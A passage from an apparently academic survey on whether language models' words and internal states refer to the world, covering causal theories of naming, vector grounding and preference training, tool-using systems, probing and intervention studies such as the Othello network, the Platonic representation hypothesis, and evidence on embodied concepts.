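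Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extended this idea to language models in 2024. Rhee reports their central point, that a model's inputs are strings people have used to refer to things, not bare strings. This distinguishes a model from Putnam's ant. Churchill had no part in producing the ant's track, whereas "Peano" is in a model's training text because people used the name to talk about Peano. If the model belongs to the community that uses the name, its own "Peano" could refer to him too.

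The word's history also has to be the right one. "Paris" names a capital city, a town in Texas and a Trojan prince, and a model learns from text about all three, whereas a person who learns the name from a friend's holiday stories has one obvious chain to follow. Rhee thinks a chain can explain how a word stays connected to something in the past, but not how a speaker selects among the things the word has become associated with. On Rhee's account, a model selects by using context to activate one group of associations and suppress others. This addition seems necessary, because if a model's answer mixed the Texan town's population with the French city's museums, it would be hard to say which place the answer was about.

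### Whether passing on a name takes an intention

Kripke added that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If Kripke heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor when he called the animal. In 2025 the philosopher Gary Ostertag raised the difficulty that a language model may be unable to intend anything.

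Millière and Buckner describe two ways around Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to use a name as earlier speakers did. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention that people have. Kripke required the intention to keep later uses consistent with earlier ones, and developers build models to continue the patterns of earlier text. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement. She cites children, and people who utter a name involuntarily, as evidence that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass a name on.

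Koch's proposal deals well with the aardvark, since a model won't rename Napoleon unless something in its text leads it to. But a name's referent can change even when speakers try to keep to past usage. In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo presumably intended to use the name as others did, but he misunderstood it and applied it to the island, and everyone followed him. Even in people, then, intention doesn't guarantee that a name keeps its referent, so it is less obvious that a machine without intentions must fail.

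Pepp's view is plausible for the words themselves. A photocopy of a biography of Napoleon is about Napoleon, regardless of how the copier works. But for the same reason, the view can't show much about the model that produced the words. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald embrace the comparison with a copier. On the view they call bibliotechnism, a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, and its output has derived meaning because it descends from text that people wrote.

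### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald found a problem for their own view. Someone can ask a chatbot to draw a castle out of keyboard characters and name its parts. If the chatbot calls the left tower "Bramblewick" and later says that Bramblewick has no windows, the name seems to refer to that tower. But nobody had used that name for the tower before, so its reference can't have come from the training text.

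They reply by attributing beliefs and intentions to models. On an interpretationist view, the chatbot meant to name the tower if that is the simplest workable explanation of what it does. Pepp suggests that a model might need only a more primitive ability to have a particular object in mind, without beliefs or intentions about it.

Old words might also explain the new name. The chatbot introduced "Bramblewick" as a label for "the left tower of this castle", and each word in that description has a history. The girl who learned "zebra" as "horse with stripes" got a new word in much the same way. This explains which object the name would pick out, but something still has to make it a name for that object and not just a string printed next to a picture. If the user and the chatbot both keep using "Bramblewick" for the tower, and the chatbot corrects itself after describing the wrong one, that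 seems enough to establish a name. The reference then comes partly from how the model uses the word, and a printing press can't use words in this way.

### Five things called grounding

Theories about chains of use concern a model's words, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière are mainly concerned with its internal states. Their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* circulated from 2023 and appeared in its final form in February 2026. Harnad had asked how symbols could have intrinsic meaning, and they ask the same about the vectors that a language model computes with. They argue that some of a model's states are about things outside language, whether or not anyone interprets them.

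They first distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. The examples here show what each would involve for a state associated with the word "hamburger".

| Kind of grounding | What the state is connected to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Hamburgers |
| Sensorimotor | States for the look, the taste and the movements of eating one |
| Relational | States for other words, such as "beef" and "lunch" |
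| Communicative | What another speaker understands by "hamburger" |
| Epistemic | Stored facts, such as the entries in a menu database |

Only referential grounding connects the state to hamburgers themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, and so don't explain how any representation refers to the world. This applies even to Harnad's solution if it ties words to sensory images, because we then need to explain what makes an image an image of a hamburger. They allow an exception for logical words like "and". Rhee notes that in the published version "sensorimotor grounding" can also mean direct contact between sensors and the world, which Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think is necessary for reference.

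### The indirect link and the further training

One account of referential grounding sets two conditions, both from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about a thing, and evolution or learning must have favoured the state because it carries that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the information condition is the easy one. People write about the world they live in, so their text reflects it in the arrangement of words as well as the choice of words. Storytellers usually report events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", and writers tend to put words for closely related things near one another. A model trained on text therefore has an indirect causal link to what the text describes. People depend on such links too. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people who have only read about it can think about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière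 acknowledge that a model differs substantially from humans in depending *completely* on other people's contact with the world.

The condition about learning is harder to meet, because the first stage of training rewards a model only for predicting text. Their main argument relies on what developers do next. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. A rater marks "Canberra" as the better answer. One common method, direct preference optimisation, then adjusts the weights to increase the ratio

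r = P(preferred answer) / P(rejected answer)

while keeping the model fairly close to its original behaviour. Here r starts at 0.5. If training changes the probabilities to 0.05 for "Sydney" and 0.9 for "Canberra", r rises to 18. Over many such questions, training strengthens the internal states that help the model give accurate answers. Whether an answer is accurate depends on Australia, not on which city people mention more often. So these states acquire the function of carrying information about Australia, and they can fail at it. On this view, a model that sometimes makes things up can still have states with content, just as a frog that swallows pellets can.

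Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough to connect words to the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network may predict text more efficiently if it keeps track of the situation instead of memorising the descriptions. They find this most plausible in restricted domains such as board games, where the rules determine what can come next.

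The main argument has a weak point, which is its reliance on raters. If all the raters believed that Sydney was the capital, training would favour "Sydney", so one could say that the model's states have the function of tracking what raters believe. The same problem arises with the frog, whose states could be said to track either dark specks or food. But the developers use the raters' beliefs as a guide to the facts, which is a reason to say that the states are about the facts. That reason is stronger when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, announced in January 2025, a computer ran some of the model's programs on test cases, and the results determined the reward. People wrote the tests, but their beliefs about a program didn't affect whether it crashed.

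Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that a model is already impressive before this stage, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure gave it aboutness. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive output without any. Suppose one model goes through both stages of training, and another goes through only the first but happens to end up with exactly the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the odd consequence that the two would give the same answers to every question, yet states that owe their content to the raters in the first model would lack it in the second.

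### Why a body is neither necessary nor sufficient

If these conditions are the right ones, reference doesn't require a body, because a model without one can meet them. Image input or a robot body isn't sufficient for reference either. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, was trained to match images with their captions, and it could succeed by matching patterns in pixels to patterns in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore doubt that its states have the function of representing anything beyond those patterns, even though every photograph came from a real scene. Similarly, connecting a language model to a robot that carries out its commands adds no new reference if nothing the robot does affects the model's states.

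The claim that a body isn't sufficient seems right, and it fits what happened when we imagined swapping two of SayCan's labels. But CLIP is a harder case than they suggest. Whether a network is trained on captions or on text alone, it might do better by keeping track of the scene. So if training on captions gives a model no function that concerns the world, it is hard to see why training on text alone sometimes would.

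Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post about the paper, raised a more basic worry. Engineers also tune an ordinary industrial controller, such as one that holds an oven at a set temperature, until its internal states guide it successfully. He asked how a language model differs, given that people judge the success in both cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller has states with very simple content, because they don't claim that everything with content has a mind or understanding. But then showing that a language model has content would be a smaller achievement than it sounds.

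### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that models profit from people's contact with the world, but deny that the models thereby acquire any grounding of their own. In their phrase, models "circumvent" the grounding problem. They compare two routes from a person's situation h, meaning what she knows and wants to find out, to a set of claims about the world. On one route she consults reliable texts, which support the claims P_human(h). On the other she prompts a model and interprets its output, which gives her the claims P_AI(h). The model has served her well if

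P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

so that it has added nothing that the texts don't support. An airline's chatbot that invents a refund policy fails this test. So does a payment company's chatbot that gives a customer correct programming advice, because nothing in the company's documents supports it. The test thus measures whether an answer has the right backing, and an answer can fail it and still be true.

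People also have a direct connection to the world through experience, which Floridi and colleagues draw as an arrow that the model's route lacks. Harnad thinks grounding requires an ability to act on things, so he calls this arrow "a pale abstraction" of what is needed. The diagram can't settle the dispute because it assigns the interpretation of the output to the human user, which presupposes that the model's own states contribute no meaning.

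Floridi and colleagues also argue, without relying on the diagram, that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", and not that Paris is the capital of France. Further training makes this less convincing. People often repeat that goldfish forget everything within seconds, but developers train models to answer that this is a myth. A critic can reply that the model has then merely learned what careful people say. But one could say the same of a student who learned about uranium only from good textbooks, and she does know something about it.

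They also write that "inheritance is not possession". That is false as a general rule, since heirs own what they inherit, so we need a reason why aboutness in particular can't pass from people to a model. Cojocariu offers one in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, published in May 2026. A frog whose visual system fires at shadows goes hungry. The frog both has the visual state and needs the fly, and the fly's movements control that state from moment to moment. A language model has internal states, but it doesn't need the things its text describes, and those things don't control its states in this way. Training selects its states for producing text that satisfies raters. The raters are in touch with the world, but the model receives only a score for its text. Cojocariu concludes that teleosemantics works for frogs because they are already coupled to their surroundings, and that it can't supply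 that coupling where there is none.

He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon comes to mean deadly vacuum, and the meaning of "heavy" changes too, because things weigh about 38% of what they do on Earth. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers have written since.

This is a better version of Putnam's point about the apples. It shows that a model can't keep up with a changing world by itself, not that its states were never about anything. Either the advice is bad because it is wrong about what lies outside the door, or it is good advice about Earth. In both cases it is about something. Cojocariu compares the model to a map drawn from other maps, but that is still a map of the territory, and if a copyist puts a bridge in the wrong place, the map is wrong about the bridge. Cojocariu also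 says that nobody would claim that a photograph of a cat refers to the cat. That may be right, but a photograph can still be *of* a particular thing, as Stampe's was of Judy and not of her twin.

His observation about who needs the fly is more troubling for Coelho Mollo and Millière. The people who use a map set its standard of correctness. If a model's standard comes entirely from its raters, its states may be more like the map than like the frog's states. A defender can answer that the raters' standard, once applied in training, explains why the model's states exist and what they do, whereas nothing inside a map uses the bridge drawn on it. If that answer works, it matters less that the standard came from someone else.

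### What changes when a model uses tools

Many systems no longer fit Putnam's description of a machine confined to conversation. Suppose someone asks a language model to keep a greenhouse below 30 degrees, and gives it commands for reading a thermometer and opening the vents. The model requests a reading and receives the characters "34". It sends the command to open vent 2, waits ten minutes, requests another reading and gets "33". It sends the command again, and the next reading is "29". It writes a note in a file that it will read the next day: "vent 2 sticks, send the command twice".

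The thermometer and the vent provide something like Putnam's entry and exit rules. If the greenhouse burned down, the readings would stop or change, and so would what the model wrote. The system can also detect some of its mistakes. If someone swapped the labels on the indoor and outdoor thermometers, opening the vent on a cold day would not lower the reading marked "indoor", and the model could infer that the labels were swapped. A model can also detect a mistake when a laboratory runs an experiment it designed and the result contradicts its prediction.

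Floridi and colleagues class the output of tools as more content for the model to process, and say that "iterating ungrounded steps does not yield grounding". The model does receive "34" as characters, and the man in Searle's room would learn nothing about heat from them. But Floridi and colleagues define content as text that people wrote, and nobody wrote "34", which came from the temperature of the air in the greenhouse. The model may still lack something else that grounding requires, but its link to the temperature no longer depends on another person's knowledge of it.

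Connecting a model to a tool doesn't automatically give the model's states a new function, since its weights may not change. If developers train the model on the results of its actions, training keeps certain states because they help to cool greenhouses, as with the kitchen robot. If they only connect a finished model to the thermometer, its states have only the functions they gained in earlier training, such as using reported measurements correctly. Those functions may be enough, since someone who learned about thermometers from a book can read one the first time she sees it.

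It is less clear which part of the system is about the greenhouse, and there are at least three candidates. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this question about systems that combine language models with memory and tools, and suggest that different components may get their content in different ways.

| Part | What it could be about | When it would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Greenhouses in general, which cool when vents open | If opening vents didn't usually cool them |
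| Its activity while it processes "34" | The temperature in this greenhouse now | If the sun were shining on the thermometer |
| The note in the file | Vent 2 | Once somebody had repaired the vent |

The note seems clearly to have derived meaning, because it consists of English words that any gardener could read. Yet it would guide the system in the same way if no gardener ever read it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a similar case in 1998. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes the address of a museum in his notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook entry is part of what Otto believes. If they are right, there is some reason to count the note among the system's own representations. But the file affects the vent only when the model reads it, so it seems better to say that the model and the file together represent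 the vent as sticking.

Even a part that guides the system may not represent what its builders expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents could be partly alien, because its training rewarded distinctions that people have no use for. Suppose an engineer finds a pattern of activity that appears whenever the greenhouse is too hot, and labels it "too hot". If she produces the pattern artificially and the vent opens, she has shown that the system uses it. She still has to find out whether the pattern responds to heat, to large numbers in a thermometer's reply, or to a mixture of the two that English has no name for.

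## Whether language models contain representations of the world

An engineer who labels a pattern of activity "too hot" needs a way to check the label. Researchers developed methods for this using features simpler than heat, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

### Reading, changing and correcting a state

An English verb must agree with its subject even when another noun comes between them. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. It may do so because some internal state represents the subject as plural. Millière and Buckner use this example to explain how researchers can test whether a model has such a state.

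Researchers start by training a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal vectors. The model has a vector for each word of a sentence at each layer. To test for grammatical number, researchers collect these vectors from sentences with known singular or plural subjects and train the probe to separate the two groups. If the probe also works on new sentences, the vectors carry information about number. The simplest probe is linear. It finds a direction b and calculates how far a vector h extends along it, λ = h · b. A positive λ might mean plural and a negative one singular.

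But a probe can find information that the model never uses, like the record of a tree's age in its rings. The next step is therefore an intervention, which changes the state to see whether the verb changes too. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used this formula:

h′ = h − αλb

Suppose h = (3, 5) and b = (1, 0), so that λ = 3. With α = 1 the new vector is (0, 5), which no longer carries any information about grammatical number. With α = 2 it is (−3, 5), which is as far on the singular side as h was on the plural side. The second coordinate, which might concern something else, stays the same.

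Hao and Linzen tested BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, on sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and the largest effect came from changing the vectors along eight directions at once with α = 5. BERT gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one 91.7 per cent of the time before the change, but gave the wrong verb the higher probability 84.6 per cent of the time after it. The same change had no effect on BERT's predictions of words other than nouns and verbs, whereas changes along eight random directions made those predictions far worse. So the eight directions seem to concern grammatical number and little else.

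A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In BERT's last three layers, changing the directions that the probe had found at the subject had no effect. The information had moved to the position of the missing verb, and the intervention worked again when Hao and Linzen looked for the information there.

If a state represents grammatical number, some of the model's mistakes should also be traceable to a wrong value of that state. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tested this on an older kind of network, which updates a running memory as it reads each word. A probe could read the right number from this memory 91 per cent of the time when the network went on to choose the correct verb, but only 65 per cent of the time when it chose the wrong one.

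After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". When Giulianelli and colleagues shifted its internal state towards "singular" just after the subject, "suggests" became clearly more probable. Across a set of test sentences, such corrections raised accuracy from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent, removing a third of the mistakes. This is good evidence that wrong internal states had caused at least some of them.

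Researchers disagree about whether a state must be able to misrepresent in order to count as a representation. The philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 that it must, in addition to meeting the information and use conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this requirement out of its criteria, on the ground that being right or wrong doesn't explain anything by itself. That seems reasonable for finding candidate representations, since a model that never made a mistake with verbs would give researchers no errors to trace.

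### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Whether a subject is singular or plural is a fact about a sentence, so a model could represent it without representing anything outside language. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a state that represented something other than text. They chose Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

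Li and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 and D6, without the rules or a picture of the board. Yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. It could hardly have memorised the games, because a version trained without any games that opened with C5 was almost as accurate on games that did.

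Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. A slightly more complex probe misclassified only 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent when they applied it to an untrained network.

Suppose a row begins with a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row. So if the network relies on its internal state for the second square, an intervention that changes that state from white to black should make the network stop predicting the move, unless another line makes it legal.

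Li and colleagues changed one square in each of 1,000 positions and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the network's training data.

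Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had done so badly. The network sorts discs into those of the player whose turn it is ("mine") and those of the opponent, rather than into black and white, so every disc changes category at every turn. With these categories, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc simply by adding a vector for "mine", after which the network made 0.10 mistakes per position.

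The people designing the probes thought black and white were the obvious categories, but the network divided up the game differently. If this can happen even with a board game, a failed probe for "too hot" may show only that the engineer chose the wrong category.

The result holds for more than one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, and that accuracy reached 99 per cent in "unsupervised grounding", which uses no labelled examples.

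### Many small rules

The network seems to track the Othello board using separate rules for different parts of it, whereas a programmer would write one procedure and apply it to every square and direction. Researchers who traced its individual units in 2024 found one that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It then shifts the network's states for B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". This rule applies only to that part of the board, and it sometimes gives the wrong answer because it ignores the colours of the discs already there. Later layers usually correct the mistake.

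Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of an Othello game, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can first read the whole board correctly. It may be using shortcuts that work when few squares are empty. But flipping a disc in its internal representation of the board changed its predictions correctly even in late positions, so it was still using that representation.

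Millière and Buckner call such a collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules a "bag of heuristics". Whether the network still has a world model depends on the definition. Their minimal definition is a representation that preserves the structure of something in the system's surroundings and that the system's success depends on. The requirement about success excludes the arbitrary matches behind Newman's objection. The Othello network seems to qualify, because its many crude rules together produce an accurate board. Stricter definitions require a single coherent model of the game, or the ability to try out moves before making them, and nobody has found evidence that the network tries out moves.

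### Testing for a hidden map

Making legal moves is weak evidence of a coherent model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show why with another game in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random will nearly always make a legal move, because the columns are rarely full.

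Vafa and colleagues proposed two better tests. The network should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation, and different continuations after two that lead to different situations.

They applied these tests to networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, others from routes shortest under varying traffic, and others from random wandering. All of them nearly always predicted a turn that the streets allowed, and the network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97 per cent of the time.

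| Routes used in training | Probe reads the current intersection | Same continuations from the same place (perfect score 1) | Valid routes when 10 per cent of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

The networks trained on sensible routes treated the same intersection differently depending on how the taxi had got there, and a few detours ruined their directions. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the directions of the network trained on random routes, and even that map contained impossible streets and flyovers. When they added mistakes to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. So the network's errors weren't just slips in reading out a good map.

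These results also show that a probe can detect a state indicating the taxi's location even if the network doesn't consistently use that state to work out where the taxi can go next.

The Othello network trained on random games passed both tests, but one trained on championship games failed them. Expert players and efficient drivers use only a small part of what the rules or the streets allow, so a network has less need to learn the rest to predict their records.

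Something similar can happen with physical quantities. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to give the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. But when they looked for the formula that best fitted the network's answers, they got a different one for each of five samples, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

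This is good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law, but it may still have represented something about the planets. Kepler described their orbits accurately without a law of gravity. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so training did little to make the network represent that mass.

### Cities, states and seating plans

Full-scale language models learn about far more than one game or city, and nobody has a complete list of the states of the world their training text describes. Researchers therefore usually test one kind of fact at a time. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2 models. The probes could estimate a place's latitude and longitude, or an event's date, from a model's activity as it processed the name.

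In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activated internal features associated with Texas before correctly answering Austin. When the researchers replaced these features with ones associated with California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had therefore used the Texas features as a step towards the answer, although Texas does not appear in the question.

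A language model's descriptions of places can also contain information that satellite images lack. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study that estimated the wealth of neighbourhoods from satellite images and from descriptions that a language model wrote from memory. The images alone explained about 63 per cent of the variation in wealth, and adding the descriptions raised this to about 77 per cent.

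Language models have done less well at keeping track of a described scene. Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave several models puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same possibilities as "C is in seat 3 and A is in seat 1", so a model should accept the same further statements after both. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating equivalent descriptions alike. The best score, 0.53, came from a version of Qwen 1.5. The result shows that a model can solve a puzzle without keeping a consistent record of who could be sitting where, though newer models may be more consistent.

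### Similar geometry from text and pictures

If text reflects the structure of the world, a network trained on text might come to resemble one trained on photographs. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that this is happening. Under their "Platonic representation hypothesis", networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they get larger, whether they learn from words or pictures.

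Researchers can compare how similar two networks' vectors are for different pairs of things within each network. They can't compare the vectors directly across networks, because training begins from random numbers, and even two networks trained on the same text will give "cat" different vectors.

| Pair | Similarity in the text network | Similarity in the image network |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.8 | 0.6 |
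| dog, lorry | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| cat, lorry | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Both networks put the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation between the columns is 1, the highest possible value. Matching the word "cat" with pictures of lorries and "lorry" with pictures of cats would lower the correlation to 0.5. One can therefore look for the correct matches between words and pictures, without being given any of them, by choosing the arrangement with the highest correlation.

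Ramidi and Scharp report that this can work surprisingly well. In a test with ten categories, researchers tried every arrangement and, in the best case, matched all ten correctly. They also used the method to sort photographs from a standard collection into ten classes without labelled examples, and got 51.1 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In another study, a program matched two new words to two new images. It was right about 80 per cent of the time when given 21 correct pairs beforehand, and about 90 per cent when given 83.

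People disagree about how much this similarity proves. Ramidi and Scharp raise the worry that the methods create some of it, since most networks use similar mathematics to turn their data into vectors, much as a ZIP archive gives very different files the same format. But a common format wouldn't reveal which word belongs with which picture, so it can't easily explain the successful matching. Human labels don't seem to explain it either, because image networks trained without labels resembled text networks more closely than image networks trained with labels did.

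The similarity is far from complete. Half of the photographs were sorted incorrectly, and comparisons with brain activity give much weaker results. In one study that Ramidi and Scharp cite, the correlation between two text models and brain recordings from people listening to stories was below 0.1. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument also assumes that each event corresponds to exactly one observation in each medium, and each observation to exactly one event, but a real description such as "a dog on a lawn" fits many photographs.

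Ramidi and Scharp accept that shared structure exists but deny that it reveals the fundamental nature of reality. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, even though dragons don't exist. This is a good objection to the Platonic part of the hypothesis, but not to the more modest idea that most of the shared structure comes from the world that people write about and photograph.

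### Whether shared structure could ground meaning

Ramidi and Scharp think the shared structure could offer a new answer to the symbol grounding problem. People come across mountains and trails together, so the two appear together in people's writing and photographs, and networks trained on either associate them. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that a language model's words could get their meanings from such patterns, provided the world caused the patterns in the right way.

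They apply this to Bender and Koller's octopus, which taps the cable between two islands. If the octopus also had a camera, it could work out how images relate to one another, look for the same structure in the islanders' words, and so discover which word goes with coconuts. It could then use that match to produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one.

This is a convincing account of how the octopus could learn what the islanders' words refer to. But Ramidi and Scharp assume that the octopus already knows what its images are of, and matching images with words can't explain how it knows that. An octopus with no camera would have no images to match with the words.

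Shared structure also can't distinguish water from the similar liquid on Twin Earth, because photographs and texts from the two planets would give networks the same geometry. Ramidi and Scharp can reply that different liquids caused the two sets of texts. But then causal history would fix the reference, and they don't explain in detail what makes a causal history the right one.

The proposal also needs a way to distinguish a mistake from an unusual pattern. If people often write that goldfish are forgetful, a text network may put "goldfish" close to "forgetful". Comparing the network with other data might reveal a mismatch, but it wouldn't determine which of the two was wrong.

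Rhee gives relations among words a more limited role. He thinks a model uses them to draw on connections to the world that people have already established, but that they can't replace those connections. This view fits the evidence better because it explains why internal structure affects what a model does without assuming that the structure fixes reference by itself.

### What the flipped disc is about

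The probes and interventions on the Othello network show that its states carry information about the board and that the network uses this information, but they don't establish what those states refer to. A program generated the 20 million random games, so there were no physical discs or boards for them to be about. If the programmer had named the squares from the opposite corner, so that C5 became F4, the collection of games would have had the same statistics, because rotating the board by half a turn changes neither Othello's opening position nor its rules. Training could then have produced the same network, so the network's internal geometry can't determine which of the two squares "C5" names.

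Replacing the Texas features changes the model's answer as we would expect if they represented Texas, but we would expect the same change if they represented what people write about Texas. Deciding between these interpretations requires a theory of reference, such as one based on the history of the word or on what training selected the features to do.

Whether a representation is correct also depends on its function. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained networks that had learned Othello to report the whole board. The reported boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. When the researchers gave networks small new tasks that depended on the board, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

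A wrong colour that makes no difference to the legal moves is a mistake if the function of the network's states is to track the board, but not if their function is only to track which moves are legal. Probing the network cannot settle which function the states have, just as it could not settle whether the frog's states have the function of tracking food or small, dark, moving things. But further training could change the answer. If developers rewarded the network for reporting which player had more discs, every disc's colour would affect its success, and there would be a much stronger reason to call a wrong one a mistake.

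## Whether meaning requires sensation or conscious experience

A network can track the discs on an Othello board without ever having seen one. People who doubt that such a system could mean anything often object that it has no senses, or that it has no conscious experience. These objections are separate, because a robot with a camera might respond to light without experiencing anything, and a mind cut off from its body might consciously think about prime numbers without sensing anything.

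### Concepts made from perception

For most of history, philosophers thought that people think with something like mental images. *Perceptual symbol systems* (Barsalou, 1999) developed a modern version of this view. When someone strokes a cat, the sensory areas of her brain respond to its colour, warmth and purring. She attends to one component, such as the purr, and stores it in memory. After she has met many cats, these memories form what Barsalou calls a simulator, which can partly reactivate her hearing areas to simulate a purr when no cat is around. The stored components are perceptual symbols, and Barsalou thinks people reason by combining them. For example, someone judges that the animal on the sofa is a cat by connecting her cat simulator to that animal.

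The symbols in Schank's restaurant program are what Barsalou calls amodal, because they don't belong to any of the senses. An amodal symbol for blue need not resemble the symbol for green any more than it resembles the symbol for red, and the same is true of the words. But a perceptual symbol for blue uses much of the same brain tissue as seeing blue, so it resembles the perceptual symbol for green roughly as blue resembles green.

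Harnad kept arbitrary names and tied them to sensory states. Barsalou thinks this makes the names redundant. He asks why the mind couldn't think with perceptual memories of dogs alone, if a symbol for dogs has meaning only because it activates them. One objection is that nobody has a sensory memory of justice. Barsalou replies that people also remember inner events, such as comparing two things or feeling hungry, and that abstract concepts combine these with remembered scenes.

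Some of his evidence is that damage to the visual system makes it harder to think about things people know mainly by sight, such as birds. But *Modality and abstract concepts* (1999) objects that activity in perceptual areas may be an effect of using a concept, not part of the concept. For example, thinking about a lemon can make someone's mouth water, but salivating is not part of knowing what a lemon is. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes three possibilities: simulation might be necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or neither.

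### Handing Art the pen

In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported that people seem to use their motor systems to understand sentences. Participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from their bodies. They answered faster when this movement matched the one in the sentence, such as a movement towards the body for "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, or nearly 9 per cent of the average response time.

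Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, including Glenberg, repeated a version of this experiment in 18 laboratories for *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021). The team published its analysis plan in advance and analysed results from 1,278 people. The 903 native English speakers took these average times, in milliseconds, to begin their movement.

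| Movement in the sentence | Answer towards the body | Answer away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the participant | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Away from the participant | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The two cases in which the movements match average 1,935 milliseconds, and so do the two in which they don't. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

This removes one of the best-known pieces of evidence that understanding language involves simulating actions. Morey and colleagues warn against concluding that the whole theory is false, because brain recordings and other experiments also suggest the motor system is active when people process language. But even a reliable effect would have left the main question open, since a sentence might prepare someone's hand to move only after she had understood it.

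### What people blind from birth know about colour

John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone who had learned that marigolds are yellow might repeat the fact but think that "yellow" describes how marigolds feel. Marina Bedny's research group at Johns Hopkins University has tested what people blind from birth know.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into groups by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They measured how closely the blind and sighted people's sortings agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement. They also measured how consistently sighted people used the same words to describe their groups of animals.

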